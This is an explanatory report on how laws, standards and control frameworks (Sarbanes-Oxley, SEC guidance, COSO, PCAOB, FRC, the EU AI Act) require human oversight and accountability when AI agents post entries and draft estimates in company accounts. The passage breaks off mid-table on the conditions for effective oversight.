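# Human oversight of automated decision systems in financial reporting: what it requires and where it fails

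## Financial reporting and the automated systems that now work in it

Financial reporting means recording a company's transactions, making accounting estimates, and publishing financial statements with their notes. Investors and lenders rely on these statements. Companies have used computers for this work for decades, but for most of that time a person chose the accounting treatment and the software did the calculations. An automated decision system chooses or carries out an accounting action, such as classifying an invoice or posting an entry, without a person deciding each case. Some of the newest are AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out several steps toward a goal. Law and professional standards still hold people responsible for the accounts. Human oversight is what those people do to direct, watch, stop and correct the software.

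### From an invoice to the published accounts

Suppose a supplier delivers $12,000 of packaging to a manufacturer on March 28 and emails an invoice the same day. A clerk in accounts payable, the team that handles what the company owes, records the supplier, date, amount and tax. In the next step, called matching, the clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order, which lists what the company agreed to buy and at what price, and with the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the supplier billed for 1,200 boxes and the warehouse counted 1,000, the clerk holds the invoice until somebody finds out why.

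Once the documents agree, the clerk prepares a journal entry. Every entry has two equal sides, and this one adds $12,000 to packaging costs and $12,000 to the amount the company owes suppliers. Posting the entry puts it into the ledger, the company's permanent record. An entry can balance and still be wrong if the clerk picked the wrong account or month, or if a colleague had already recorded the same invoice.

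Reconciliation catches some of those mistakes. An accountant compares two records that should agree, such as the ledger's balance for this supplier and the supplier's own monthly statement, and explains every difference. Much of this happens during the month-end close, the days after March 31 when the accounting team finishes March's records. The team also records costs not yet invoiced and estimates amounts such as how much customers will fail to pay. The controller, who manages the ledger and the close, reviews the balances and locks the month's records. At the end of a quarter or year, the company combines its subsidiaries' ledgers, removes transactions between them, and writes the statements and notes.

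By then the $12,000 is included in cost of sales and, if the company has not yet paid, also in trade payables. Investors cannot see the individual amount, so trusting a total means trusting the process that produced it.

Estimates are harder to check than invoices. A clerk can check an invoice against existing documents, but nobody can know in March which customers will go bankrupt in August, so a reviewer can only test the data, method and assumptions behind that estimate.

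### Who prepares, who checks, and what a control is

Managers prepare the accounts and design the procedures around them. Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of the finance department. They test whether those procedures work and report to senior management and the board. External auditors belong to an independent firm. They gather their own evidence, mostly by sampling, and give a public opinion on whether the financial statements present the company's position fairly. For larger US public companies, they also give an opinion on the company's controls, under Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standards.

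The audit committee, a group of board members, oversees both management's reporting and the external auditor. This is hard for board members to do. In a 2025 survey by the accounting firm BDO, only 50 percent of directors rated their board as effective at challenging management's judgments and estimates.

All these people are trying to avoid a material misstatement, which is an error or omission large or important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. At a company that earns $50 million a year, recording the packaging invoice twice would be far from material, but recording every invoice from a large class of suppliers twice might be material. Even a small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a fraud.

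Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the set of procedures that give a company reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that its financial statements are reliable. Some controls prevent errors, such as an accounting system that refuses to pay an invoice without a purchase order. Others detect errors that have already occurred, such as a reconciliation with a supplier's statement that reveals a duplicate entry. A detective control helps only if someone runs it and acts on the results before the company publishes its statements. When software posts entries as soon as it processes them, the company has to rely more on detective controls.

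US companies mostly assess ICFR against the 2013 framework of COSO, a private committee that five accounting and finance associations sponsor. It has five components:

- the control environment, meaning who holds responsibility and whether they are competent and honest;
- risk assessment, such as asking how somebody might slip in an invoice from a fake supplier;
- control activities, which include the matching and approval steps above;
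- information and communication, for instance getting the warehouse's count to the clerk in time;
- monitoring activities, or checking that the other four still work.

On February 23, 2026, COSO released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, which applies the same five components to software that generates text, images and code. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends reading the guidance as an extension of the 2013 framework, which the firm calls the most commonly used one for evaluating ICFR.

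### From fixed rules to agents

Early automation in accounting ran on fixed rules. A rule might send every bill from the electricity company to the utilities account, or approve any invoice within 2 percent of its purchase order. Software robots, known as robotic process automation, apply such rules by working through screens and files as a clerk would, for example by copying a figure from an email into the ledger. A rule gives the same output for the same input every time, so a mistake in it affects every invoice it covers, but it is also easy to test. An auditor who reads the rule, tries it on each type of case and confirms that nobody has changed it since can say with some confidence how it treated thousands of invoices the auditor never checked.

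Predictive models use patterns in past data instead of written rules. From five years of payment records, a model can estimate the chance that a customer will pay late, or suggest an account for an invoice from a new supplier. Unless it is retrained, such a model usually gives the same answer to the same input. But unlike a rule-based system, it can be built correctly and still give a wrong answer. Its error rate has to be measured by comparing its outputs with cases whose answers are already known. Accuracy can also decline as conditions change, which is called drift. For example, payment records from a boom are a poor guide to how customers will pay in a recession.

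Language models can handle material that no one could write rules for in advance, such as a supply contract, an email thread about a disputed delivery, or a draft note to the accounts. Their output can differ between two runs on the same document, and it can change when someone rewords the instructions or the vendor updates the model. They write false statements as fluently as true ones. COSO calls these systems probabilistic, in contrast to the deterministic robots that its earlier guidance covered, and advises companies to treat each output as a claim that needs validation.

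Agents can act on their own errors. Through its connections to the company's other software, an agent can read a packaging invoice, look up the order, email the warehouse about missing boxes and post the entry. If it misreads the quantity, the company may send a wrong email, record a wrong entry and make a wrong payment. The agent can repeat the misreading on every invoice in that format before anyone begins the close.

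The move from repeatable to probabilistic output is the change that most disrupts how controllers and auditors are used to working. A single test shows much less about a language model than about a fixed rule, because the model may respond differently the next time. Deloitte concludes that companies have to move from assurance at one point in time to continuous monitoring of the model's performance, and COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may have to change, toward tolerances across several measures. Older techniques are still useful. Plain rules, for example, are more reliable for checking that two invoice numbers are identical, and COSO advises companies to ask whether such rules or a traditional model would do the job more reliably before they assess the risks of generative AI.

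Because product names change so quickly, COSO classifies generative AI by what a system does, and arrives at eight capability types. In an accounts department they look roughly like this:

| Capability type | What it might do with the month's records |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Read the supplier, date and amount from an emailed invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Convert the supplier's product names into the company's own item codes |
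| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match the invoice to the purchase order and post the entry |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Pull balances from the ledgers, run reconciliations, assign follow-up tasks and assemble a package for review |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Draft the estimate of unpaid customer debts |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scan entries for duplicates and odd amounts |
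| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarize a long contract or a new accounting standard |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answer an accountant's questions in a chat window |

The sequence runs from raw document to decision, which helps trace where an error began. COSO warns that bad data from extraction carries into every later process, and that a small mapping error during transformation can corrupt a large dataset without anyone noticing. The risk with chat tools is more ordinary. People come to rely on answers that nobody has verified, because these tools are often the easiest to start using and the least formally governed.

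An executive order of September 29, 2026, told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". It left legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* The new term does not imply any particular level of capability. It may also reach company filings. President Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US public companies, plans to make the term mandatory, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*. As of November 29, the commission had not issued such a rule, Faisal reported in *Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'* (2026).

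### How many finance departments use AI

Trade articles in 2026, such as Malhotra's *Too Much AI, Too Soon* (2026), often report that active use of AI in finance rose from 30 percent to 75 percent in two years. The statistic comes from KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that also sells AI consulting to finance departments. KPMG surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries in March 2026, and the 75 percent matches the sum of the shares it places at the "deploying" (38 percent) and "scaling" (37 percent) stages.

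The sample leans toward AI adopters. Every respondent had direct knowledge of how their finance function uses AI, so companies that use little of it are probably under-represented. Technology and financial services supplied 58 percent of respondents, and KPMG acknowledges that both sectors are over-represented. All the companies had revenues of at least $250 million, or $500 million in the United States.

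The claim that use has doubled is less certain than the 75 percent figure itself. KPMG asked different questions in 2024, of 2,900 respondents, and calls the comparison only directional. The starting point is also in some doubt. FM magazine's *Artificial intelligence ROI exceeds expectations for many*, reporting earlier KPMG data, put the share of organizations using AI to a moderate or large degree in their financial operations above 40 percent. A rise from that share to 75 percent would be less than a doubling.

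Other surveys make that level look plausible. The consulting firm Protiviti, which also sells finance technology advice, surveyed 902 finance leaders worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Its *2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report* (2026) states that 77 percent of finance groups use AI, 14 percent under a defined strategy and 63 percent without one. The research company Gartner (2025) found a lower figure a year earlier, 59 percent of 183 finance leaders in May and June 2025, up from 58 percent in 2024 and 37 percent in 2023. Gartner (2026) has since described finance departments as moving AI rapidly from experiment into production but getting less value from it than their chiefs expected. Together, these surveys suggest that most finance departments in larger companies now use AI for something.

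Finance teams often use AI for work other than preparing the accounts. In Protiviti's survey, 76 percent of AI users apply it to financial forecasting and 50 percent to compliance and regulatory reporting, a category wider than financial statements. Its use for process automation fell from 66 to 56 percent, though Protiviti thinks this may be an anomaly. Use in accounting judgments is growing. BDO's *Beyond adoption*, which draws on the firm's 2026 survey, describes finance teams applying AI to tax calculations, valuations and impairment assessments (tests of whether an asset is still worth its recorded value), with documentation and evidence lagging behind.

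Figures for agents are much less settled. In KPMG's survey, 537 of the 1,013 respondents, or 53 percent, put their finance function at the scaling stage or beyond with agents. Six months earlier, PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reported that nearly 7 percent of chief financial officers at large US companies were using agents in live finance work and another 5 percent were running pilots. Some of that gap may be real growth, but more of it probably comes from who answered and what they counted, since KPMG's definition includes any system that can plan, reason, act and learn even "semi-autonomously". Protiviti did not count agents separately. Neither firm's published figures show how many companies let an agent post to the ledger, the number that would matter most here.

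### A company with an agent in its ledger

A company that sells goods on credit to other businesses might give an agent access to its accounting system to handle 20,000 entries a month. For each entry, the agent reads the documents, proposes a match and an account, and attaches a confidence score. If the score is above the company's threshold, the agent posts the entry. Otherwise it sends the entry to the controller, who decides.

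COSO describes a very similar arrangement for reconciliations. The company validates the threshold before relying on it, and any item that breaches policy goes to a person, whatever its score. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged record, and later sampling to confirm that accuracy has held up. Validation matters because the system produces the confidence score itself, and a score of 95 percent is informative only if about 95 in 100 entries with that score are right.

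At month-end the agent also drafts the estimate of unpaid customer debts. Say customers owe $10 million. The agent sorts the debts by age and applies a loss rate to each group:

| Age of debt | Amount owed | Loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | $8.0 million | 0.5% | $40,000 |
| Up to 90 days late | $1.5 million | 4% | $60,000 |
| More than 90 days late | $0.5 million | 40% | $200,000 |
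| Total | $10.0 million | | $300,000 |

It then writes a paragraph justifying the rates. Raising the last rate from 40 to 60 percent would add $100,000 to the expected loss and reduce the month's pre-tax profit by the same amount, and no invoice or bank statement could show which rate is right. The controller reads the draft before the company uses it. The entries above the threshold, however, are in the ledger before anyone has looked at them, and they become part of what the controller approves by locking the month.

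## Who answers for an automated entry: what laws and standards demand

If a whole class of the agent's entries turns out to be wrong, regulators will question the controller, the finance chief, the chief executive and probably the auditor, because nobody can fine the agent or take away its license.

Accountability means having to answer for a result, which includes explaining it and bearing the consequences if it is wrong. Control here means being able to change the result, though accountants also use "a control" to mean a procedure such as invoice matching. Accountability and control often belong to different people. A systems specialist who sets the agent's confidence threshold can change how thousands of invoices are treated without signing anything. The vendor can also change this by updating the model, but owes the company's investors no explanation. The finance chief signs for the whole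 ledger but may never have seen the threshold.

Most rules on financial reporting specify who is accountable but leave that person to obtain the knowledge, authority and staff needed to control the reporting. This approach makes sense because a detailed rule about software would be out of date within a year. But a company can satisfy the letter of most of these rules with a signatory who could not have changed anything.

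### What US executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no material untruth and presents the company's finances fairly. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, which implements Section 302, also requires them to certify that they are responsible for establishing, maintaining and regularly evaluating the company's internal controls.

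Presenting finances fairly takes more than following each accounting rule. Dorsey's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2002), a law firm's briefing, describes fair presentation as including the choice of appropriate accounting policies and any extra disclosure investors need for a complete picture. An agent that applies a permitted but badly chosen loss rate to customer debts can therefore create a problem for the people who certify the financial reports, even if every calculation is correct.

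Officers certify that the report is accurate to their knowledge, so a finance chief who doesn't know that the agent is misreading invoices can truthfully sign that statement. In the same certificate, the officers state that they designed the controls, or supervised the people who did, so that important information would reach them. If they never arranged to hear about the agent's errors, that statement may be false.

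Section 906 requires a separate certification and carries criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the law's requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the violation is willful. An honest mistake about what an agent did is not a crime under this section.

Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to take back bonuses that executives earned on figures the company later had to correct. The rule reaches back three years and applies whether or not the executive did anything wrong. More than any other US duty, it holds executives accountable for errors they did not control.

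Section 404 adds a yearly report on internal control over financial reporting. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) requires management to state in that report that it is responsible for establishing and maintaining adequate controls, and to assess whether they work. Management cannot call the controls effective if it finds even one material weakness, a gap that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through unnoticed.

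### The books, and who authorized the entry

The duty to keep an accurate ledger dates from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which Congress passed partly to stop companies from hiding bribes in secret funds. The duty is codified in *15 USC 78m*, which requires public companies to keep records that "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect" their transactions. They must also maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization".

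The law blog SEC Actions points out that the record-keeping duty has no materiality threshold and doesn't require guilty intent. A duplicate $12,000 packaging invoice therefore makes the books wrong, even though it would never change an investor's mind. Not every clerical slip is a violation, because the law requires only "reasonable" detail and assurance, defined as the level that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. Individuals commit a crime only if they knowingly falsify records, get around the controls or fail to put them in place. A company can face civil charges even if nobody acted knowingly. In December 2024, for example, a utility company settled SEC charges that its controls had failed to ensure accurate records of surplus materials.

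The phrase "general or specific" shows that Congress never expected a manager to approve each transaction. Management can authorize a class of transactions, such as every invoice under $20,000 that matches its order and delivery record, and a machine can post entries within that class as lawfully as a clerk can.

Agents make it hard to tell which transactions a general authorization covers. Suppose the warehouse's count is missing, and the agent accepts in its place a photograph of the delivery note that the supplier emailed. If the agent followed a fixed rule, anyone could check whether the rule allowed this. But if management told the agent to "resolve unmatched invoices", reasonable people could disagree about whether that instruction authorized accepting the photograph. The statute does not settle the question. A company that wants to rely on general authorization should write the agent's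 limits narrowly enough for an outsider to tell when the agent has crossed one.

### A 2007 standard applied to a 2026 system

The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management’s Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) gives the most detailed official explanation of how management should judge whether its controls work. Companies may use another method, but following this one satisfies the evaluation requirement. Management first identifies the controls that address the risk of a material misstatement, then gathers evidence that they operate, with more evidence where the risk is higher.

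The guidance does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who acts before an output takes effect. It accepts controls that are "completely automated". It even leans toward them, noting that management may find automated controls more efficient to evaluate than manual ones if the company has good general controls over its computers, such as limits on who can change a program. In one example, an estimate depends on software that collects data and people who choose assumptions. The guidance rates the software as lower risk than the people because the system is stable.

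That example assumes that the machine is stable and a person supplies the judgment. An agent that drafts the estimate of unpaid debts also makes judgments, and its vendor may update it in the middle of the quarter. A company that classifies the agent as "automated" and tests it lightly has therefore misapplied the guidance. The guidance lists complexity, the amount of judgment involved and dependence on other controls as signs that a control might fail. By those signs, an agent warrants heavy testing, preferably by people who do not run it.

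The guidance also contains the closest thing in US rules to a demand for control in the sense of power. Management must consider whether "the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". This test is usable for entries that the agent refers to the controller, who has to understand them and be able to reject them. For entries above the threshold, the agent performs the matching alone, so no person performs the control. The sensible reading is that whoever monitors the agent takes on that role, and needs the authority to suspend the agent and the competence to know when. But the SEC wrote the sentence for controls performed by people, and a company could argue that it does not apply.

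Under the guidance, the seriousness of a deficiency depends on what misstatements could reasonably get past the controls, even if none has happened yet. A second control can make up for a weak one only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Suppose a company spends $30 million a year on packaging, and a $2.5 million error would be material. The only check on the agent's entries is the controller's monthly comparison of totals with the budget, and the controller investigates only differences of more than 10 percent. The agent could then misstate the year's packaging costs by nearly $3 million without prompting an investigation, so the comparison does not make up for the missing review.

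The SEC lets managers of small companies count their daily interaction with the controls as evidence that the controls work, provided they are directly involved in the work or directly supervise it. An owner who sat beside the bookkeeper could rely on this. If an agent posts the entries overnight, the owner sees far less of the work and needs other evidence.

### What the SEC added in 2026

The SEC has chosen reminders over new rules. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the commission, told a conference on June 4, 2026 that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive rules, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. Dusza pointed companies to COSO's framework and the 2007 guidance.

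A company may rely on a payroll or invoicing service without knowing that the provider has added AI to it, and Dusza questioned whether managers had "the right handle on what these systems are". Companies usually get assurance about a provider from a report by the provider's own auditor, but the report is little help if it covers the provider's access controls and leaves out the AI model.

The second concern was the reliability of data. Auditors have long tested this, but AI uses far more data, both in training and in daily use. If a master file listed the wrong payment terms for a customer, for example, the error would affect every estimate that an agent drafts from them.

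Dusza's third concern was management's risk assessment. A small group of specialists used to control changes to accounting systems, but companies now encourage staff at every level to build their own AI tools. A risk assessment that management updates once a year may therefore miss most of the tools in use. A year earlier, another SEC official, Anita Doutt, had also stressed risk assessment, along with the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025).

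Ho also reported that Dusza said the staff would probably issue reminders over the next few months, but declined to promise any. On December 3, 2026, the SEC published a statement by its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, titled *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting: The Guiding Principles Still Hold* (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl says that management remains responsible for accurate statements and effective controls, and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. He acknowledges that the technology can make financial analysis more efficient and help to spot unusual transactions, but says it can also introduce errors and fraud because it is opaque, probabilistic, adaptive and able to run on its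 own.

Hohl says companies should have people review more until they have fully established that a system is reliable. Companies may later cut back on having people verify each output in real time, but they may not end human oversight, and management is accountable throughout for the system's design, deployment, output and monitoring. According to 观点新媒体, Hohl treats overreliance on AI as a failure of human accountability.

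The chief accountant's statement is useful, but it does not carry the force of a commission rule. It confirms that a company may let an agent post entries without prior approval, which the 2007 guidance already implied. It is harder to decide when a system has proved reliable enough for people to step back, and for that Hohl refers companies to their existing control frameworks. Companies also remain responsible for automated entries even though vendors already have a good deal of the control.

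The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has taken the same position. He said firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*, and the commission will not dictate which models they use. Investors may not learn much about how companies meet that responsibility. An SEC advisory committee recommended that companies disclose how, if at all, their boards oversee AI. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* notes that the recommendation is not binding, and quotes Atkins warning that too much information can obscure more than it reveals.

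### What auditors must do themselves

The external auditor has separate duties and cannot meet them by citing management's. In the United States, these duties come mainly from the PCAOB. Its standard on supervision, AS 1201, makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and its performance. The partner and senior staff must explain to team members the purpose of their work, have them report significant issues, and review what they produce. How closely they supervise depends on the risk of misstatement and on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability.

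The PCAOB wrote AS 1201, its supervision standard, for human assistants. A partner can judge a second-year associate from past work and a few questions, and the firm can discipline or retrain the associate. The standard does not treat software as a team member. In practice, the person who used the tool is responsible for its output as if it were their own work, and the partner is responsible for supervising that person. AS 1201 leaves it to professional judgment whether a partner can supervise such work well without understanding the tool.

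Newer amendments, which the PCAOB adopted in 2024, cover technology-assisted analysis, meaning the use of software to examine a company's electronic records. They apply to audits of financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025, so most companies will first be audited under them for their 2026 accounts. The amendments matter because audit firms now use AI to assess complete populations of journal entries, a practice described in the speech that the board published as PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025).

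Suppose a tool reads all 240,000 of a company's entries for the year and flags 900 as unusual. Under the amendments, the auditor must investigate the flagged entries and determine whether they point to misstatements or weak controls. If the other 239,100 entries could still contain a material misstatement, the auditor must gather more evidence about them too. The auditor must also test the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside and passed on to the auditor, for instance by checking that nobody altered it. The amendments cover data analysis in general and set no requirements specific to language models.

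Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, argued in November 2025 that audit firms needed principle-based guidance on model validation, documentation and quality control (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The board issued a request for comment in 2026, so its requirements may change. Its chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

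In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) holds that the human auditor stays accountable whatever tools the firm uses, and it distinguishes reviewing an output from overseeing a system. The UK auditing standard on quality management, ISA (UK) 220, requires the engagement partner to be sufficiently and appropriately involved throughout the audit, so a partner who only signs the opinion does not meet the standard.

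Under the FRC's corporate governance code, for financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, boards of UK listed companies must declare whether their material controls were effective at year-end or explain why they have not done so. This is milder than Sarbanes-Oxley because a board can explain instead of complying, but it still gives directors a reason to find out what an agent is doing in the ledger before they make the declaration.

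### The accountant's personal duty

Company law and auditing standards mostly bind senior people. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants also binds any member of a professional body that has adopted it, including a junior accountant who reviews an agent's reconciliations. Since December 2024, it has included specific duties on technology. An accountant who intends to use technology's output must determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose.

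The code lists what to consider, and the list is more practical than most of the law. Relevant factors include:

- how much the accountant will rely on the output;
- whether someone has tested the technology for this purpose;
- whether the inputs are suitable;
- what controls the employer has over the system;
- whether the accountant can understand and explain the technology, or can reach an expert who does.

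It also lists automation bias among the things that can distort an accountant's judgment. This bias is the tendency to favor an automated output even when other information casts doubt on it.

Under the code, accountability does depend on something like control. An accountant who cannot explain the system, has no expert to ask and knows of no testing has strong grounds to conclude that using its output is inappropriate. The code also forbids accountants to knowingly associate themselves with misleading information or to let pressure from others override their duties. A controller can cite it when a finance chief presses to close the books by Friday.

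The code offers only limited protection, though. The controller may have to choose between following the code and keeping the job, and the code cannot give anyone the authority to switch off an agent. It also does not bind a finance chief who does not belong to a professional body. UK accountancy bodies published their own draft statement in June 2026, but it creates no duties as a draft.

### Why EU law covers only part of this field

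Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal text on human oversight. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organizations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These two articles come much closer to a legal right to control than the US rules do.

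Very little of the EU AI Act applies to bookkeeping. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, and its list of high-risk uses does not include preparing company accounts. The list does include evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A company that sells on credit to other companies can therefore let an AI agent estimate its bad debts without meeting the human oversight requirements of Article 14. If it sells to consumers and uses AI to decide who may pay later, the scoring system is high-risk. The company might also use those scores to estimate its bad debts, and the strict rules for the scoring system would not cover that accounting judgment. The distinction is even less clear for sole traders, who are both businesses and individuals.

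The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duties on these listed uses. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to December 2, 2027.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives individuals a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, legal authorization and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

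Posting a supplier's invoice to the wrong month has no comparable effect on an individual. Both EU laws protect people from decisions about them. Accounting rules are instead meant to protect investors from false totals. For the accounts themselves, the Accounting Directive makes the members of a company's board collectively responsible for drawing up and publishing the statements, and it has no equivalent of Article 14.

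### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one way this method can go wrong a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over within seconds. Much of the public discussion afterward was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish also draws attention to the system's design, which had left them watching for hours and then required skilled action in an emergency.

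A controller can easily end up in this position, signing off on the month's accounts after others have made the main decisions about the system. The vendor may have chosen the model, the systems team set the threshold, and the finance chief cut two reviewers from the budget because the agent had made them unnecessary. Many US companies add to the danger with sub-certifications, internal statements that controllers and division heads sign to support the chief executive's certificate. These can help reveal problems, but they can also shift responsibility down to someone who had no say in buying the system.

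Elish's evidence is a few case studies from aviation and nuclear power, which cannot show how often the pattern occurs. Oversight should also be easier in accounting than in flying, because a financial controller usually has days rather than seconds to act and can refuse to close the month's books.

Defenders of personal liability can reasonably reply that someone who must answer for a system has a reason to make it work. A finance chief who could blame the vendor would be tempted to buy the cheapest agent and ask few questions. One who could lose a bonus or face the SEC is more likely to restrict what the agent can post, insist on testing and pay for reviewers. Sarbanes-Oxley rests on this idea, since it stopped chief executives from using the excuse that they didn't know what was in the accounts.

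The reply is convincing for executives, who can act on the incentive because they control budgets, contracts and the pace of adoption. It is much weaker for the controller, who may have none of those powers, and for the clerk who clears the agent's exceptions. More liability will make them more anxious but won't make the agent more accurate. Even executives can take an easier route than building good controls by collecting signatures showing that somebody reviewed the output, which will serve them just as well if errors never come to light.

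So liability should follow the power to change the system and increase with seniority. Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, has argued for something similar in audit firms. In December 2025, he suggested that PCAOB inspections focus more on a firm's quality management. That would move accountability toward the firm's leadership and away from individual partners and teams, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Unveils Ambitious Agenda for Audit Oversight, Standard Setting* (2025). The PCAOB's new quality control standard takes a similar approach, but the PCAOB delayed its effective date by a year. A company's board can apply the principle now. Before it accepts a controller's signature on an agent's work, it can check that the controller has the authority to restrict the agent, the time to examine its entries and the backing to keep the month's books open.

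| Rule | Whom it binds | What the human must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Sections 302 and 906 | Chief executive and finance chief of US public companies | Review and certify each report, and answer for the controls | How much they must know about an agent |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404, with the 2007 guidance | Management of US public companies | Assess controls every year and keep evidence | Who "performs" a fully automated control |
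| Books-and-records rule | US public companies | Keep accurate records and authorize transactions | How far a general authorization stretches for an agent |
| SEC chief accountant's statement, December 2026 | Nobody formally; addressed to management | Review more until the system proves reliable, and never end oversight | When a system is reliable enough |
| PCAOB standards on supervision and technology-assisted analysis | Auditors of US public companies | Supervise the team and investigate flagged items | How to supervise work done with a language model |
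| FRC position and ISA (UK) 220 | UK auditors | Stay accountable and involved throughout | How much involvement is enough for each tool |
| International ethics code | Members of bodies that adopt it | Determine whether using the output is appropriate | What a junior accountant can do if overruled |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 for listed uses) | Makers of high-risk systems; Article 26 binds users | Understand, override and stop the system | Nearly all accounting uses |
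| GDPR, Article 22 | Organizations that decide about individuals by machine alone | Intervene and reconsider when a person contests a decision | Entries and estimates that affect no individual |

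## What makes human oversight meaningful

The SEC's chief accountant would let a company stop checking each of an agent's outputs, but not end human oversight. To follow that advice, a company has to know what counts as oversight. People in accounting use the word loosely, often for any procedure that a manager initials at the end.

### Approval, review, monitoring and oversight

Approval is a decision that lets something take effect, such as posting an entry, releasing a payment or locking the month's records. A person can approve something without examining it. Review means checking a system's finished output against evidence, such as comparing a posted invoice with the purchase order. Monitoring means watching how a system behaves across many outputs. Deloitte suggests tracking transaction volume, transaction size and the percentage of outputs that people override, which can reveal drift.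 Oversight is the wider activity of directing, watching, stopping and correcting a system, and can include the other three.

In the company that uses an agent in its ledger, the controller approves entries below the confidence threshold, reviews the draft estimate of unpaid debts, and approves the whole month by locking it. Until month-end, monitoring is the only human check on entries above the threshold.

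The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026), published for UK audit firms, distinguishes review from oversight by timing. Review covers a tool's final outputs, while oversight of an agent happens as it works, at defined control points where the system must wait for, or report to, a person. A firm might place a control point when an intermediate result is ready, before the agent takes a certain action, or after a set amount of time or activity. The person may examine the result, authorize the agent to continue, or choose its next step. This meaning of oversight is narrower than the ordinary one, which also includes checking the final output.

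The timing of human review matters because agents build on their own mistakes. A person who catches a misread quantity at a control point only has to correct one number, but by the final review the agent may already have acted on it.

The FRC uses "human in the loop" for anyone who directs, authorizes or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs, a broader definition than many writers use. Others use "human on the loop" for a person who only monitors the system and can intervene. Having a person in either role does not guarantee quality. The FRC warns that a person at a control point can cause a deficient output by misunderstanding the task, lacking technical knowledge or trusting the system too readily.

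Auditors faced the same problem with human work long before agents. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, a signature on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review works. An auditor has to look at how the reviewer found and investigated differences, what the reviewer concluded, and whether the reviewer had the competence and authority for the job. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013) lists weak testing of management's reviews among the failures PCAOB inspectors often cited. In the 2010 inspections, auditors had too little evidence for their opinion on controls in 46 of 309 audits, though that count includes every kind of failing in control audits.

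### Four things a person needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. The last column below translates their conditions into accounting terms.

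| Condition | What the person needs | In an accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that changes the outcome | Authority to block a posting, suspend the agent or hold the month open |
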